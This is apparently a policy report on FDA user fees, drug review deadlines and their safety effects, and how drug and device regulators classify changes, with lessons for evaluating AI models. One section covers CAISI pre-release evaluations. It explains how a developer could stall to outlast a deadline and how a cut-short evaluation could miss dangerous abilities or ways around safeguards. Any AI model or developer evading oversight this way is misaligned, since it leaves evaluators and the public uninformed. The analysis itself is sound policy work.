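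The fee changes every October 1, and the FDA publishes the new amount about 60 days beforehand. Companies have little financial reason to hurry a filing into September or hold it until October to get the lower fee. The fee fell by $81,250 on October 1, 2026, but a drug that will earn $100 million a year brings in about $274,000 a day, so its maker would lose money by waiting even one day.

Hurrying to submit before a fee increase makes slightly more sense. The fee rose by nearly $400,000 in October 2025, so a company whose application was ready in September had good reason to submit it that month. But a company that submitted an unfinished application risked losing a quarter of the fee and several months. Some companies may well have moved a submission by a few days, which annual totals would not show. To detect this, someone would have to count submissions by day or week on both sides of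 October 1, over several years, and check whether September was busier before fee increases than before cuts.

### Generic drugs, medical devices and biosimilars

Congress extended user fees to medical devices in 2002 and to generic drugs in 2012. Both programs began charging on a known date for submissions that had been free, but they also copied PDUFA by tying the money to review goals, so a before-and-after count of submissions has the same flaw as the one for 1992. A jump in an existing fee would be more informative, provided that review times and scientific requirements stayed the same. The best comparison would also include a type of submission that remained free, so that a general boom or slump in the industry was not mistaken for an effect of the fee.

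Generic drugs deserve that kind of study more than new ones do. A generic has to compete on price, sometimes with many others, so it is easier to imagine one that would barely earn back its application fee. Patients would also be worse off without it. In its 1983 study, the FDA had trouble deciding whether to treat the review of a generic as a service to the company or to the public, since approval could bring a much cheaper drug to market.

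The generic industry's proposed renewal would cut application fees and raise program fees to compensate. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) describes these as the program's largest proposed decrease and increase. Lower application fees should encourage companies to apply for more marginal products, while companies that already have many products on the market would pay more. The proposal doesn't prove that the current application fee discourages anyone, because its purpose may be to steady the program's income, which was the main reason for a similar change to PDUFA in 2017.

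Lachman Consultants reports that fees for biosimilars, which are close copies of biologic drugs, stayed flat or fell for fiscal 2027, while the FDA's estimate of the number of applications rose significantly. It says the expected growth in applications caused the fees to fall. That is more likely than lower fees attracting more companies, though the fee and application figures alone could easily be misread that way.

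### What the 2026 renewal agreement would change

The agreement, which would take effect in October 2027 if Congress adopts it, uses fees much more openly to steer companies. It would halve the application fee for drugs with data from an early-stage (Phase 1) US trial, to get companies to run their first human trials in the United States instead of abroad. BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* describes this as a lower fee for development programs that originate in the United States.

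The FDA (2025) had first proposed a tougher plan. Companies that ran no Phase 1 trial in the United States would have paid higher fees, with annual payments starting when they asked the agency for permission to test a drug in people. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) put the penalty at $10 million and the discount that replaced it at $2 million. Industry negotiators had questioned why the FDA wanted to use fees to attract trials, when faster development and review might also attract them.

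Annual charges during development would have been much riskier than the application fee. By the time a company applies for approval, it has trial results and a fair idea of what the drug will earn. Most drugs that enter human testing never reach that stage. In the 1983 study, the FDA's drug center argued that a fee at the testing stage would discourage innovation, and noted that only a quarter of requests to begin testing came from commercial sponsors. Four out of five of those never led to a product.

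The discount may turn out to be smaller than it sounds. Unless Congress changes the formula, the FDA will still need to raise a fifth of its target from applications, so it will have to charge more per application to make up for the discounts. If a share *q* of paying applications qualifies for half price and nothing else changes, the full fee rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *q*/2).

If half of applicants qualify, the full fee rises from $4.6 million to about $6.1 million, and the discounted fee is about $3.1 million. Companies with a US trial would pay $1.5 million less than today, and those without one would pay $1.5 million more. If every applicant qualified, the full fee would double, and everyone would pay the same as now after the discount. So the discount would restore part of the penalty that industry had negotiated away, although ten-year averaging in the fee formula would delay the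 effect.

A saving of about $2 million is unlikely to decide where many companies test their drugs. Trial costs, the speed of local approvals and access to patients probably matter more. The saving also arrives years after the trial, and only if the drug reaches an application. Unless the final rules prevent it, a company could run its main early trials abroad and add a small US study later to qualify. At an April meeting the FDA (2026) held with patient and consumer groups, participants asked whether the discount would increase the number of applications. Some also suggested that later trials, which involve more patients, would be more useful to have in the United States.

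The agreement would limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. Makary's FDA described this as part of its America First policy, and the limit is presumably meant to encourage young companies to set up there. Three-quarters of the waivers since 2022 went to US-based applicants, according to the FDA. At the average rate for fiscal 2022 through 2025, the change would affect about four full-fee equivalents a year.

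Like the companies Crawford had in mind, those few are small and have no approved drug to bring in money for the fee. Some will find the money, and others may license the drug to an American partner or drop their plans for the US market. Industry negotiators worried about drugs for conditions that lack good treatments. The FDA replied that other waivers would remain available, but it had not checked whether past small-business waivers had gone to such drugs. A separate clarification, which industry accepted in talks with the FDA, confirms that the agency counts affiliates when it decides whether a business is small. This makes it harder for a large company to get a waiver through a small subsidiary.

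The proposed half fee on supplements targets companies that start with a rare disease and expand later. The FDA originally asked for a full fee. Under the terms Akin Gump describes, a rare-disease drug would also lose its exemption from the annual program fee once it was approved for a common disease.

Industry objected to calling the existing arrangement a loophole. Its negotiators told the FDA (2025) that Congress had intended fee-paying companies to subsidize work on neglected diseases, and that new fees could lead small and mid-sized companies to choose larger markets instead. The FDA responded with sales data for the drugs concerned and said an application fee was unlikely to discourage companies from developing products that sold so well. On the fee itself, the FDA has the better argument, because a company would owe nothing until it had an approved drug and wanted to sell it to a larger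 group of patients. A drug that treated only rare diseases would remain exempt. The industry's concern is stronger for a small company whose second market is also modest.

Patch tests would become exempt, to encourage applications for new allergens that the FDA thinks the fee has discouraged. This should be the easiest of the changes to check. If manufacturers file several applications soon after October 2027, having filed almost none while the fee applied, the fee was probably the obstacle.

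The new supplement charge, which would take effect on the same date, could show whether fees affect when companies file. If the charge covers drugs already on the market, a company planning to add a common disease to an exempt drug's approved uses might save about $2.3 million by filing in September 2027 instead of October. That is 28 times the change in the application fee in October 2026, and companies have known about the proposal more than a year in advance. A cluster of such supplements just before the deadline would be much better evidence of an effect on timing than anything in the annual totals.

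## What did companies get for the fee, and did review deadlines affect safety?

Companies got a larger FDA review staff and a date by which they could expect an answer. Since 2008, researchers have argued about whether the deadlines also led the FDA to approve drugs that later proved dangerous. Good evidence shows that approvals cluster just before a deadline. The evidence that those drugs are less safe is weaker, because it depends on few cases and on disputed data.

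### A date for a decision

The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications on time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that means within ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Priority drugs are those that would significantly improve on existing treatments or treat a condition that has no satisfactory one. Both periods start at the end of the 60-day filing period, so the company waits about twelve or eight months after applying. If the active ingredient is not new, the ten or six months start when the FDA receives the application.

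The fees also pay for work before and after the review. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, lists meetings with companies that are still developing a drug, and safety monitoring once the drug is on sale. The meetings have their own response times. Staff at the FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though fees paid for only part of that growth.

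Reviews got much faster, but sources disagree about when. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The GAO gave the same two figures for 1987 and 1992, which seems to put the improvement before the fees. But if the GAO sorted applications by the year they arrived, the FDA would have reviewed many of the 1992 group after the new deadlines took effect, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Either way, it is hard to say how much of the drop the fees caused.

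An average time to approval of 19 months is compatible with a review goal of ten or twelve months, because the goal covers one round of review. The time to approval can also include later rounds and the months a company spends fixing problems between rounds.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later wrote about an FDA for AI, studied the deadlines with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all the new drug molecules the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A severe problem meant a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or withdrawal from the market.

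The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug center, also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the study's near-deadline group should have been much larger.

Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. Among drugs approved from 1993 through 2005, 15 percent of the 88 approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, the first would have had about four, so the finding rests on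 roughly nine extra drugs, which is why a few disputed warnings mattered so much.

The near-deadline group was only 28 percent of the total, far less than the vast majority Throckmorton described. This may be because a drug sent back for a second round of review gets a new deadline. The FDA could count such a drug as approved just before its deadline, while a researcher counting from the original submission would put it outside the near-deadline group.

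Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data on 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 through 2008. The review goal for standard drugs had dropped from twelve months to ten in 1997, so they could check whether the timing of approvals shifted too. Their estimates imply that a drug still under review in its tenth month was about 19 times as likely to be approved that month under the new goal as under the old one. A drug still under review in its twelfth month was only about a third as likely to be approved that month. The first figure is imprecise because very few drugs had been approved in the tenth month under the old goal, but the shift would be hard to explain without the deadline.

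To study safety, researchers compared 337 drugs from the years after the fees began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures are adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's record of earlier approvals and other factors. Withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can produce a very large ratio.

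Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials settle the label's wording and the plans for managing known risks. They also note that rejecting a drug before the deadline returns the work to the company and carries less risk to the FDA's reputation. Some hurried reviews may therefore have ended in unnecessary rejections, but the study could not detect them because it included only approved drugs.

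Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and adjusted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, had a reason to defend the agency, but the FDA also knows its own records better than outsiders do. With so few cases, their result is compatible with no effect or a moderate one, but it makes ratios as large as three or seven harder to defend.

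Some better evidence that hurry can cause harm comes from a different deadline, the end of the calendar year. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15 percent of US approvals since 1980 came in December, nearly twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. The figure was 21 percent in a sample covering Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. The FDA's review clocks start whenever a company applies, and its fiscal year ends in September, so neither explains the December rush. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were trying to finish pending work before the new year.

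Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, and companies did not appear to have timed their applications to get a December review. Adverse effect reports are a rough measure of safety because popular drugs generate more reports, but the US result held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size.

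### What faster access was worth

A review deadline that lets through a few additional dangerous drugs could still benefit patients overall if it gets useful drugs to them sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that PDUFA's faster reviews were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion. Companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of that, and consumers received the rest. The researchers equated the total gain to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

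The years gained are calculated by dividing the dollar gains, including company profits, by $100,000 per year of life, so they don't count patients who lived longer. The comparison between gains and safety costs also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of life. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the maximum safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, which corresponds to valuing a year of life at $100,000 to about $300,000. The $16.6 billion figure is higher than the lowest estimate of the gains.

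Philipson and colleagues called their figure for losses an extreme upper bound, because they attributed every withdrawal to PDUFA and assumed that nobody had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. But the figure relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and many go unreported. Those reports implied about 1,350 deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2005, FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated from patient records that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44 percent of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total lost to Vioxx alone was more than 600,000 years, about twice the highest estimate of the gains from PDUFA.

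Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so the harm from the drug may not be attributable to PDUFA. Still, one mistake about a widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster reviews, and a study that relies on voluntary reports could easily miss most of the harm.

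Studies of review length also disagree. The economist Mary Olson found in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects in an FDA reporting system. Another 2008 paper, by Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, used the same system and found no significant link.

### Does an agency serve the companies that fund it?

When the law passed, critics said that making the FDA depend on drug companies for money created a dangerous conflict of interest, according to Harvard Magazine. The FDA has since become more dependent on the fees, which paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews in 2008 and 77 percent of the program's cost in fiscal 2025.

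The FDA has very little financial reason to approve any particular drug. A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides. Most of the money comes from annual fees on approved drugs, but the law sets the total in advance, so an extra approval mostly reduces what other companies pay rather than adding to the FDA's revenue.

The FDA has a stronger reason to keep the industry as a whole content, because it has to negotiate a new agreement every five years. KFF Health News notes that no law requires the agency to meet its review goals, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that missing them could put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. They add that a missed deadline is visible immediately, while the consequences of a poor decision may take years to emerge. An official worried about the next renewal would therefore pay more attention to the deadline than to the risk of a poor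 decision.

American Action Forum reports that the FDA must consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly during these negotiations and publish minutes of its meetings with industry within 30 days. These groups only partly offset industry's influence on safety, since organized patients were among the strongest supporters of faster reviews in 1992.

The studies of deadlines don't show that the fees themselves were to blame. The December rush occurred in several countries, and no agency's fees depended on the month it approved a drug. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same review goals might hurry in the same way. The FDA also relaxed its approach to deadlines in the spring of 2008 but kept collecting fees, so an agency can loosen its deadlines without giving up fees.

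About half of recent applications were exempt from the fee but faced the same review goals, so exempt drugs could be compared with those whose makers paid. If exempt drugs approved near a deadline had as many later problems as paid ones, the fee for an individual application would be an unlikely cause. The comparison would not show whether dependence on the industry affects the FDA's standards in general, because those standards apply to both groups.

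### If an AI evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework includes a deadline that would work very differently. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, with funding from Congress, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

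When the FDA misses a review goal, the drug stays off the market until the agency makes a decision. The company loses sales in the meantime, so it has a strong incentive to answer reviewers' questions quickly. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that expected embarrassing findings could benefit from answering slowly.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If three developers submit models on the same day, the third evaluation cannot start until week six. The third developer could release its model in week eight, when CAISI had done a third of the evaluation. Under a rule like the FDA's, the developer would have to wait until CAISI finished in week twelve.

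The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the proposed requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. It expected the main constraint to be the cost of scarce experts, more than computing power, which would keep CAISI from quickly adding capacity when several models arrived together. It suggested that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

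OpenAI's concern is reasonable, though. Without a deadline, an underfunded office could hold up a product indefinitely, and Congress could in effect ban new models by cutting the office's budget. Automatic release also gives up less than it would at the FDA, because CAISI could not stop the model even if it finished the evaluation on time. The public would still lose information. An unfinished evaluation is likely to be too reassuring, since evaluators who stop early have had less time to find a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards.

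The lack of a veto could also weaken the evaluations that CAISI did finish. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA can insist on particular tests because companies need its approval to sell their drugs. CAISI would have less influence over a developer that could release its model whatever the results. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed testing. Automatic release after a missed deadline would do much more damage under that regime, because it would allow the release of a model that the government might have blocked.

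Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The review clock could start only when the submission is complete and pause whenever the evaluator is waiting for the developer. Extensions could have a maximum length, so that a slow evaluator could not block a model indefinitely.

Cohen and colleagues suggest checking drugs approved in a year-end rush a second time before they go on sale. An AI evaluator could similarly keep testing a model that was released when the time for review ran out. This would help most with models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access. A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them for anyone to download.

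## How do drug and device regulators tell a new product from a change to an old one?

Regulators mostly sort changes by how likely they are to affect a product's safety or performance. The maker first decides which class a change belongs to, and officials can overrule that decision. Drug regulators also have a few fixed rules. In the United States, for example, a new active ingredient needs a new application, however small the chemical difference.

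The FDA had to settle these boundaries almost as soon as it began charging fees, because a company that could put ten drugs in one application could pay one fee for all of them. The FDA's archived index, *PDUFA Guidance Documents*, lists interim guidance from July 1993 on fees for applications that companies had withdrawn or the agency had refused. It also lists a paper on common fee issues that the FDA had revised by December 1994.

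### What can share an application

FDA's *Submitting Separate Marketing Applications and Clinical Data* (2004) sets out which products belong in the same marketing application. The guidance isn't legally binding, but FDA still referred companies to it in *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2017* (2020).

| Difference between the products | Can they share an application? |
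|---|---|
| Active ingredient, including another salt of the same drug | No |
| Route into the body | Only if the composition is identical |
| Dosage form, such as tablet or liquid | Only if the composition is identical |
| Strength | Yes, if the ingredients, form, route and general use are the same |
| Color, flavoring or preservative | Usually |
| Inactive ingredient that needs its own clinical study | No |
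| Container size | Yes |
| Disease or group of patients | Yes, if the company submits the uses together |

Most of these rules group products that reviewers can judge from the same evidence. A sterile liquid that patients can either inject or inhale may go in one application because both versions are the same liquid in the same vial. When a drug is sold together with a device, FDA may review them in one application or in separate ones, according to its *Application User Fees for Combination Products* (2024).

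The rule on uses depends on timing. A company can apply for approval in five diseases at once and pay one fee. If it wants to add a sixth during the review, it has to file a separate original application for that disease, or wait for approval and then file a supplement. The FDA objects to companies "developing the product on the review clock" and wants applications to be complete when they arrive. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if a developer swapped in a newer checkpoint halfway through testing.

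If a company combines products in one application that should be separate, the FDA asks for the missing fees but proceeds with the review, provided the application is otherwise ready. The company can appeal. A company that is unsure whether it can combine products therefore risks little by trying. The agency may also split one application between two review divisions and track the parts separately while charging a single fee, so the unit it charges for can differ from the unit it reviews.

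The FDA also had to define clinical data, since the fee for an application that needs them is twice the fee for one that doesn't. It counts reports of trials that the company presents as adequate and well-controlled tests of safety or effectiveness, if those reports are a primary basis for approval. Both the company's own studies and published ones count. The FDA also counts comparisons with another product if the company needs them to claim a comparable clinical effect.

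Plenty of data from human patients falls outside the definition of clinical data, including case reports that lead a company to add a side effect to the label and data that support a new restriction on use. The exclusion made sense when supplements with clinical data carried a fee, because it let companies add warnings without paying.

### One drug and five changes

Novo Nordisk applied in December 2016 to sell Ozempic, an injection for type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it under application 209637, and the company has since filed changes to the drug as numbered supplements to that application.

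In March 2019, Novo Nordisk submitted Supplement 3, asking the FDA to add a new use, reducing the risk of heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events. In May 2021, it submitted Supplement 9, asking the FDA to allow a higher weekly dose of 2 mg, in a more concentrated solution. The company needed approval before making either change. The request for the higher dose relied on a trial with 961 participants, according to FDAnews' *FDA Approves Higher Dose of Novo Nordisk’s Type 2 Diabetes Drug* (2022), so it would have counted as a change with clinical data.

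The table shows the fee for each step under the old rules (at fiscal 2017 rates) and under the current rules. The factory and label changes are hypothetical.

| Step | What the company files | Old charge | Charge in fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | New application | $2,038,100 | $4,600,753 |
| New use, with a clinical trial | Supplement, approved beforehand | $1,019,050 | None |
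| New strength, with a clinical trial | Supplement, approved beforehand | $1,019,050 | None |
| New factory | Depends on the factory and the work done there | No supplement fee, but up to $512,200 a year for the factory | None |
| Stronger warning on the label | Supplement, with the change made at once | None | None |
| Editorial correction to the label | Line in the annual report | None | None |

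The program fee today applies to each strength, so the 2 mg dose could add $416,857 a year to the company's bill. Even before 2017, the supplement would have carried no fee if the new strength had needed only a study of how much drug reached the bloodstream.

Ending supplement fees also removed a reason for companies to put several uses in one application. At 2017 rates, a company paid about $2 million for two uses in one application and about $3 million if it added the second use later. It now pays the same either way, except when applying first for only a rare-disease use avoids the fee altogether.

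The procedures in the table come from a federal regulation, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. A change with "substantial potential" to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency needs FDA approval before the company ships the altered drug. For a change with moderate potential, the company usually notifies the FDA in a supplement and waits 30 days. It can then ship the altered drug unless the agency has told it that information is missing or that the change needs approval. The FDA lets companies make some moderate changes as soon as it receives the supplement. Companies report changes with minimal potential in their next annual report.

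A move to a new factory can fall into nearly any of these classes. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), which covers most conventional drugs but excludes many biotechnology products, recommends prior approval if the agency has never inspected the site for that type of work. Moving production of an ordinary tablet to a site that has passed inspection takes 30 days' notice. A company that moves only the outer packaging can report it at the end of the year.

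Labels work in a similar way, with an exception for safety. A company generally needs approval before it changes a drug's label, but it can add or strengthen a warning immediately and let the FDA review the wording afterward. A change to the summary at the top of the label still needs approval first. Whether a company has to wait therefore depends partly on the size of the change and partly on whether it would help sell the drug or warn about its risks.

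### How much work a change creates

The FDA used to charge half the new-application fee for a supplement with clinical data, which seems to have been much more than the work justified. For its 2017 fee notice, the agency estimated that new applications, averaging about 147 a year, took 36 percent of its review workload, while supplements about effectiveness, averaging 196, took 7 percent. Per submission, these supplements therefore took about a seventh as much work as new applications.

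Each manufacturing supplement took about one thirty-fifth as much work as a new application, but there were 2,368 of them a year. Together they created as much work as 67 new applications, and companies paid no supplement fee for any of them.

The FDA has tried to reduce the number of small reviews. After manufacturing supplements had been increasing for several years, the FDA listed more changes that companies could put in an annual report, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) explained. Officials chose these changes after reviewing the types that companies had been submitting. This approach is useful for a new regulator, which can require filings for a wide range of changes at first, find out which ones almost never matter, and then stop reviewing those individually.

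### Why the annual fee stops at five products

When Congress replaced the factory and product fees in 2017, it limited the new program fee to five products per approved application. FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2022* (2023) gives the example of a tablet in ten strengths, whose maker pays five fees. If an application covers *n* products that owe the fee and the fee is *F*, the company pays

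*F* × min(*n*, 5).

The previous law had no such limit, according to an older edition of the U.S. Code. In fiscal 2017, companies paid $97,750 for each product and $512,200 for each factory, however many drugs the factory made. Companies that shared a factory split its fee. The FDA set the first program fee, for fiscal 2018, at $304,162.

Suppose a drug had a factory to itself. If it came in one strength, its annual bill fell by half, from $609,950 to $304,162. If it came in ten strengths under one application, the bill barely changed, from $1,489,700 to $1,520,810. Without the limit, it would have doubled to about $3 million. The limit therefore protected companies with many versions of one drug from a change that otherwise favored drugs with few versions.

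It also lowers annual fees for companies that combine products in one application, but only when there are more than five. A company with eight strengths in one application pays five fees in fiscal 2027, or about $2.1 million. If it had split them evenly between two applications, it would pay eight fees, or $3.3 million, plus a second application fee at the start. A company with four strengths pays the same annual amount with one application or two.

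The rules on separate applications restrict how far companies can act on this incentive. A company can't put eight different drugs in one application to reach the limit. Even the same drug can need a second application. Novo Nordisk had to file one for Rybelsus, a tablet with the same active ingredient as Ozempic, because the form and route were different. Some companies also choose to file separately, since a few million dollars in fees matters little when they want to market a blockbuster under a second name. Novo Nordisk filed a new application for Wegovy, an injection of the same ingredient for obesity.

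Counting products still takes some effort. The FDA generally charges separately for an auto-injector and a prefilled syringe of the same strength. For injectable biologics, it looks at both the total amount of drug and its concentration. In May 2026 the agency sent companies lists of their products and asked for corrections before it issued invoices, according to Lachman Consultants. A company that forgets to report that it has stopped selling a strength may get a bill for more than $400,000.

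### When changed device software needs a new review

Medical software is a closer comparison for AI models, because its maker can change it every week and send the new version to every user overnight. Most moderate-risk devices in the United States reach the market through a notification called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA requires the maker to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in what the device is for.

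An improvement can trigger this rule as easily as a risk can. A company that changes its software to detect many more tumors is trying to affect effectiveness significantly and should expect to file. A similar test for AI models would cover a much more capable release, even if the developer had found nothing dangerous about it.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes leads a maker through a series of questions:

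1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker records its reasoning and doesn't file.
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications that the FDA last cleared? The maker again records this and doesn't file.
3. Could it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or does it require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker files.
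4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the device's intended use? If so, the maker files.

The maker of software that marks possible fractures on X-rays, for example, could patch a security hole or fix a bug that hid some of the marks without filing a new 510(k). It would probably have to file if it replaced the detection model with one that found more fractures but raised more false alarms. The number of lines of code changed wouldn't determine whether a filing was needed in any of these cases.

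A device maker has to compare a new version with the one the FDA last cleared, rather than with the version just before it. Otherwise it could make twenty small changes, none significant alone, and end up with a very different device that nobody outside the company had reviewed.

A 510(k) cost $26,067 in fiscal 2026, with a discount for small businesses. For the highest-risk devices, which need full approval, the law sets the fee for a change as a share of the full application fee: 80 percent for a major change that needs substantial clinical data, 15 percent for many other significant design changes, and 1.6 percent for a notice about manufacturing. Congress kept these graded fees for device changes but abolished them for drugs. The device fees match the amount of review work more closely, but they also give companies a reason to dispute how a change is classified, since moving it down a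 class can save most of the fee.

### Approving future changes in advance

These tests work badly for software that its manufacturer expects to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, and so without another fee.

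In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol that covers the data, retraining, testing and release of each update, and sets the results the update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. The device must keep the same intended use.

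The maker of the fracture software might plan to retrain it on X-rays from more hospitals. It could commit to testing each update on images never used in training, and to releasing the update only if the software missed no more fractures than before in any age group. An update that also looked for lung tumors would need a new submission, because the plan included no test for tumors.

Caption Guidance was an early example. It uses AI to show a person holding an ultrasound probe how to move it to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve change plans. The FDA had reviewed studies that included one in which eight nurses without specialist ultrasound training captured the images. The agency later highlighted the maker's use of a change plan for future modifications. FDA rules for this type of device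 require a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and that gives the measures and pass marks for smaller changes.

Drug companies have a similar option for manufacturing changes. Under federal regulations, a company can submit a protocol of tests for a type of change. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may let the company report the change under a less demanding class, so a change that would have needed approval might need only a notice.

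With a change plan, the regulator has to think through updates before they exist, and may receive no further fees when they arrive. A regulator that relied on a fee for each release would need to charge more for a submission that included a plan, or fund the work from an annual fee.

The plan also depends on the maker knowing what its changes might affect. That is a reasonable expectation for software with one job, such as finding fractures, because tests can cover most of what matters. It is much harder to meet for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Retraining such a model to write better code might also make it better at breaking into computers, and tests of ordinary programming alone would miss this.

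### Europe's graded variations

The European Union calls a change to an authorized drug a variation, and a 2008 regulation sorts variations by their likely effect on quality, safety and efficacy. A company can make a type IA change, which has little or no effect, and report it afterward. It must notify the regulator of a type IB change and wait 30 days before making it. A type II change could have a significant effect, so the company needs approval, and the assessment often takes 60 days. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) handles these procedures for drugs with Union-wide authorization.

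Under European rules, some changes go beyond a variation and count as an extension of the authorization, which regulators assess much as they would a new application. These normally include new strengths, along with new dosage forms and new routes of administration. The FDA, by contrast, treated Ozempic's 2 mg dose as a supplement. Two experienced regulators can therefore classify the same change differently, and where they draw the line between new and old is partly a matter of administrative convenience.

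For years the EMA charged a small fee for type IA changes, a larger one for type IB and far more for type II. A fee law that took effect in January 2025 kept charges for major variations, which take the most work, and largely moved the cost of minor ones into annual fees. This brought Europe closer to the American arrangement.

No list can cover every change, so the European system treats an unlisted change as type IB by default. The regulator can move it up to type II if it might have a significant effect, and a company can ask for a classification in advance. The FDA is stricter about changes to drug formulas and labels, which need prior approval unless a rule or guidance puts them in a lower class. The stricter default is safer but creates more reviews, which could overwhelm a small office if most unfamiliar changes turned out to be harmless.

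### Who checks the maker's choice

In all these systems the maker classifies the change because it knows what it altered and has the test results. FDA (2004) wrote this into its drug regulations, which require a company to assess how a manufacturing change affects a drug before distributing the altered version. If the company finds that the change has made the drug worse in some respect, the FDA recommends applying for prior approval, even if a change of that type would normally need only a notice. When a company makes several related changes together, the whole submission should follow the strictest class that applies to any of them.

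The company also has a reason to choose too low a class, because lower classes are faster and sometimes cheaper. The drug rules limit the damage by giving officials several chances to disagree. They can object during the 30-day wait, and if they later reject a change already in use, they can order the company to stop distributing the drug. The company must describe even minor changes in its annual report and include test data.

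Makers of devices cleared through a 510(k) face less routine scrutiny. If a maker decides that a change doesn't require a new filing, it keeps a memo in its own records, which an FDA inspector may or may not read. Olympus redesigned a scope that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts, decided that the new model didn't need its own clearance, and sold it in the United States from 2010. Several years later, the FDA learned that the company had not filed, and it disagreed with that decision. By the time the agency cleared the scope in January 2016, hospitals had linked that model to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections.

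A review in 2010 would have given the FDA a chance to ask about cleaning, though the agency might still have missed how hard the scope was to clean. Hospitals also traced infections to other manufacturers' scopes. The FDA would probably have learned of the redesign years earlier if the maker had been required to submit an annual list of every change, including those it considered too small to file.

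## How often do AI developers release models, and what changes between releases?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 63 general-purpose language models between January 2025 and December 5, 2026, or about one every 11 days. Only eight started a new generation at the top of a developer's range. The others were later versions of those models or cheaper models sold alongside them. Developers rarely disclose whether a release has a new base model. They also made some of the changes that mattered most for safety without changing the version number.

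### Counting the releases

This count covers general-purpose models that handle text and were available to ordinary customers. Each model name counts once, dated from the day customers first had access, so a preview and the stable version that followed it are one release. It excludes models for images, video, speech and robots; models whose parameters anyone can download; and versions that OpenAI tuned only for chat or for one kind of work.

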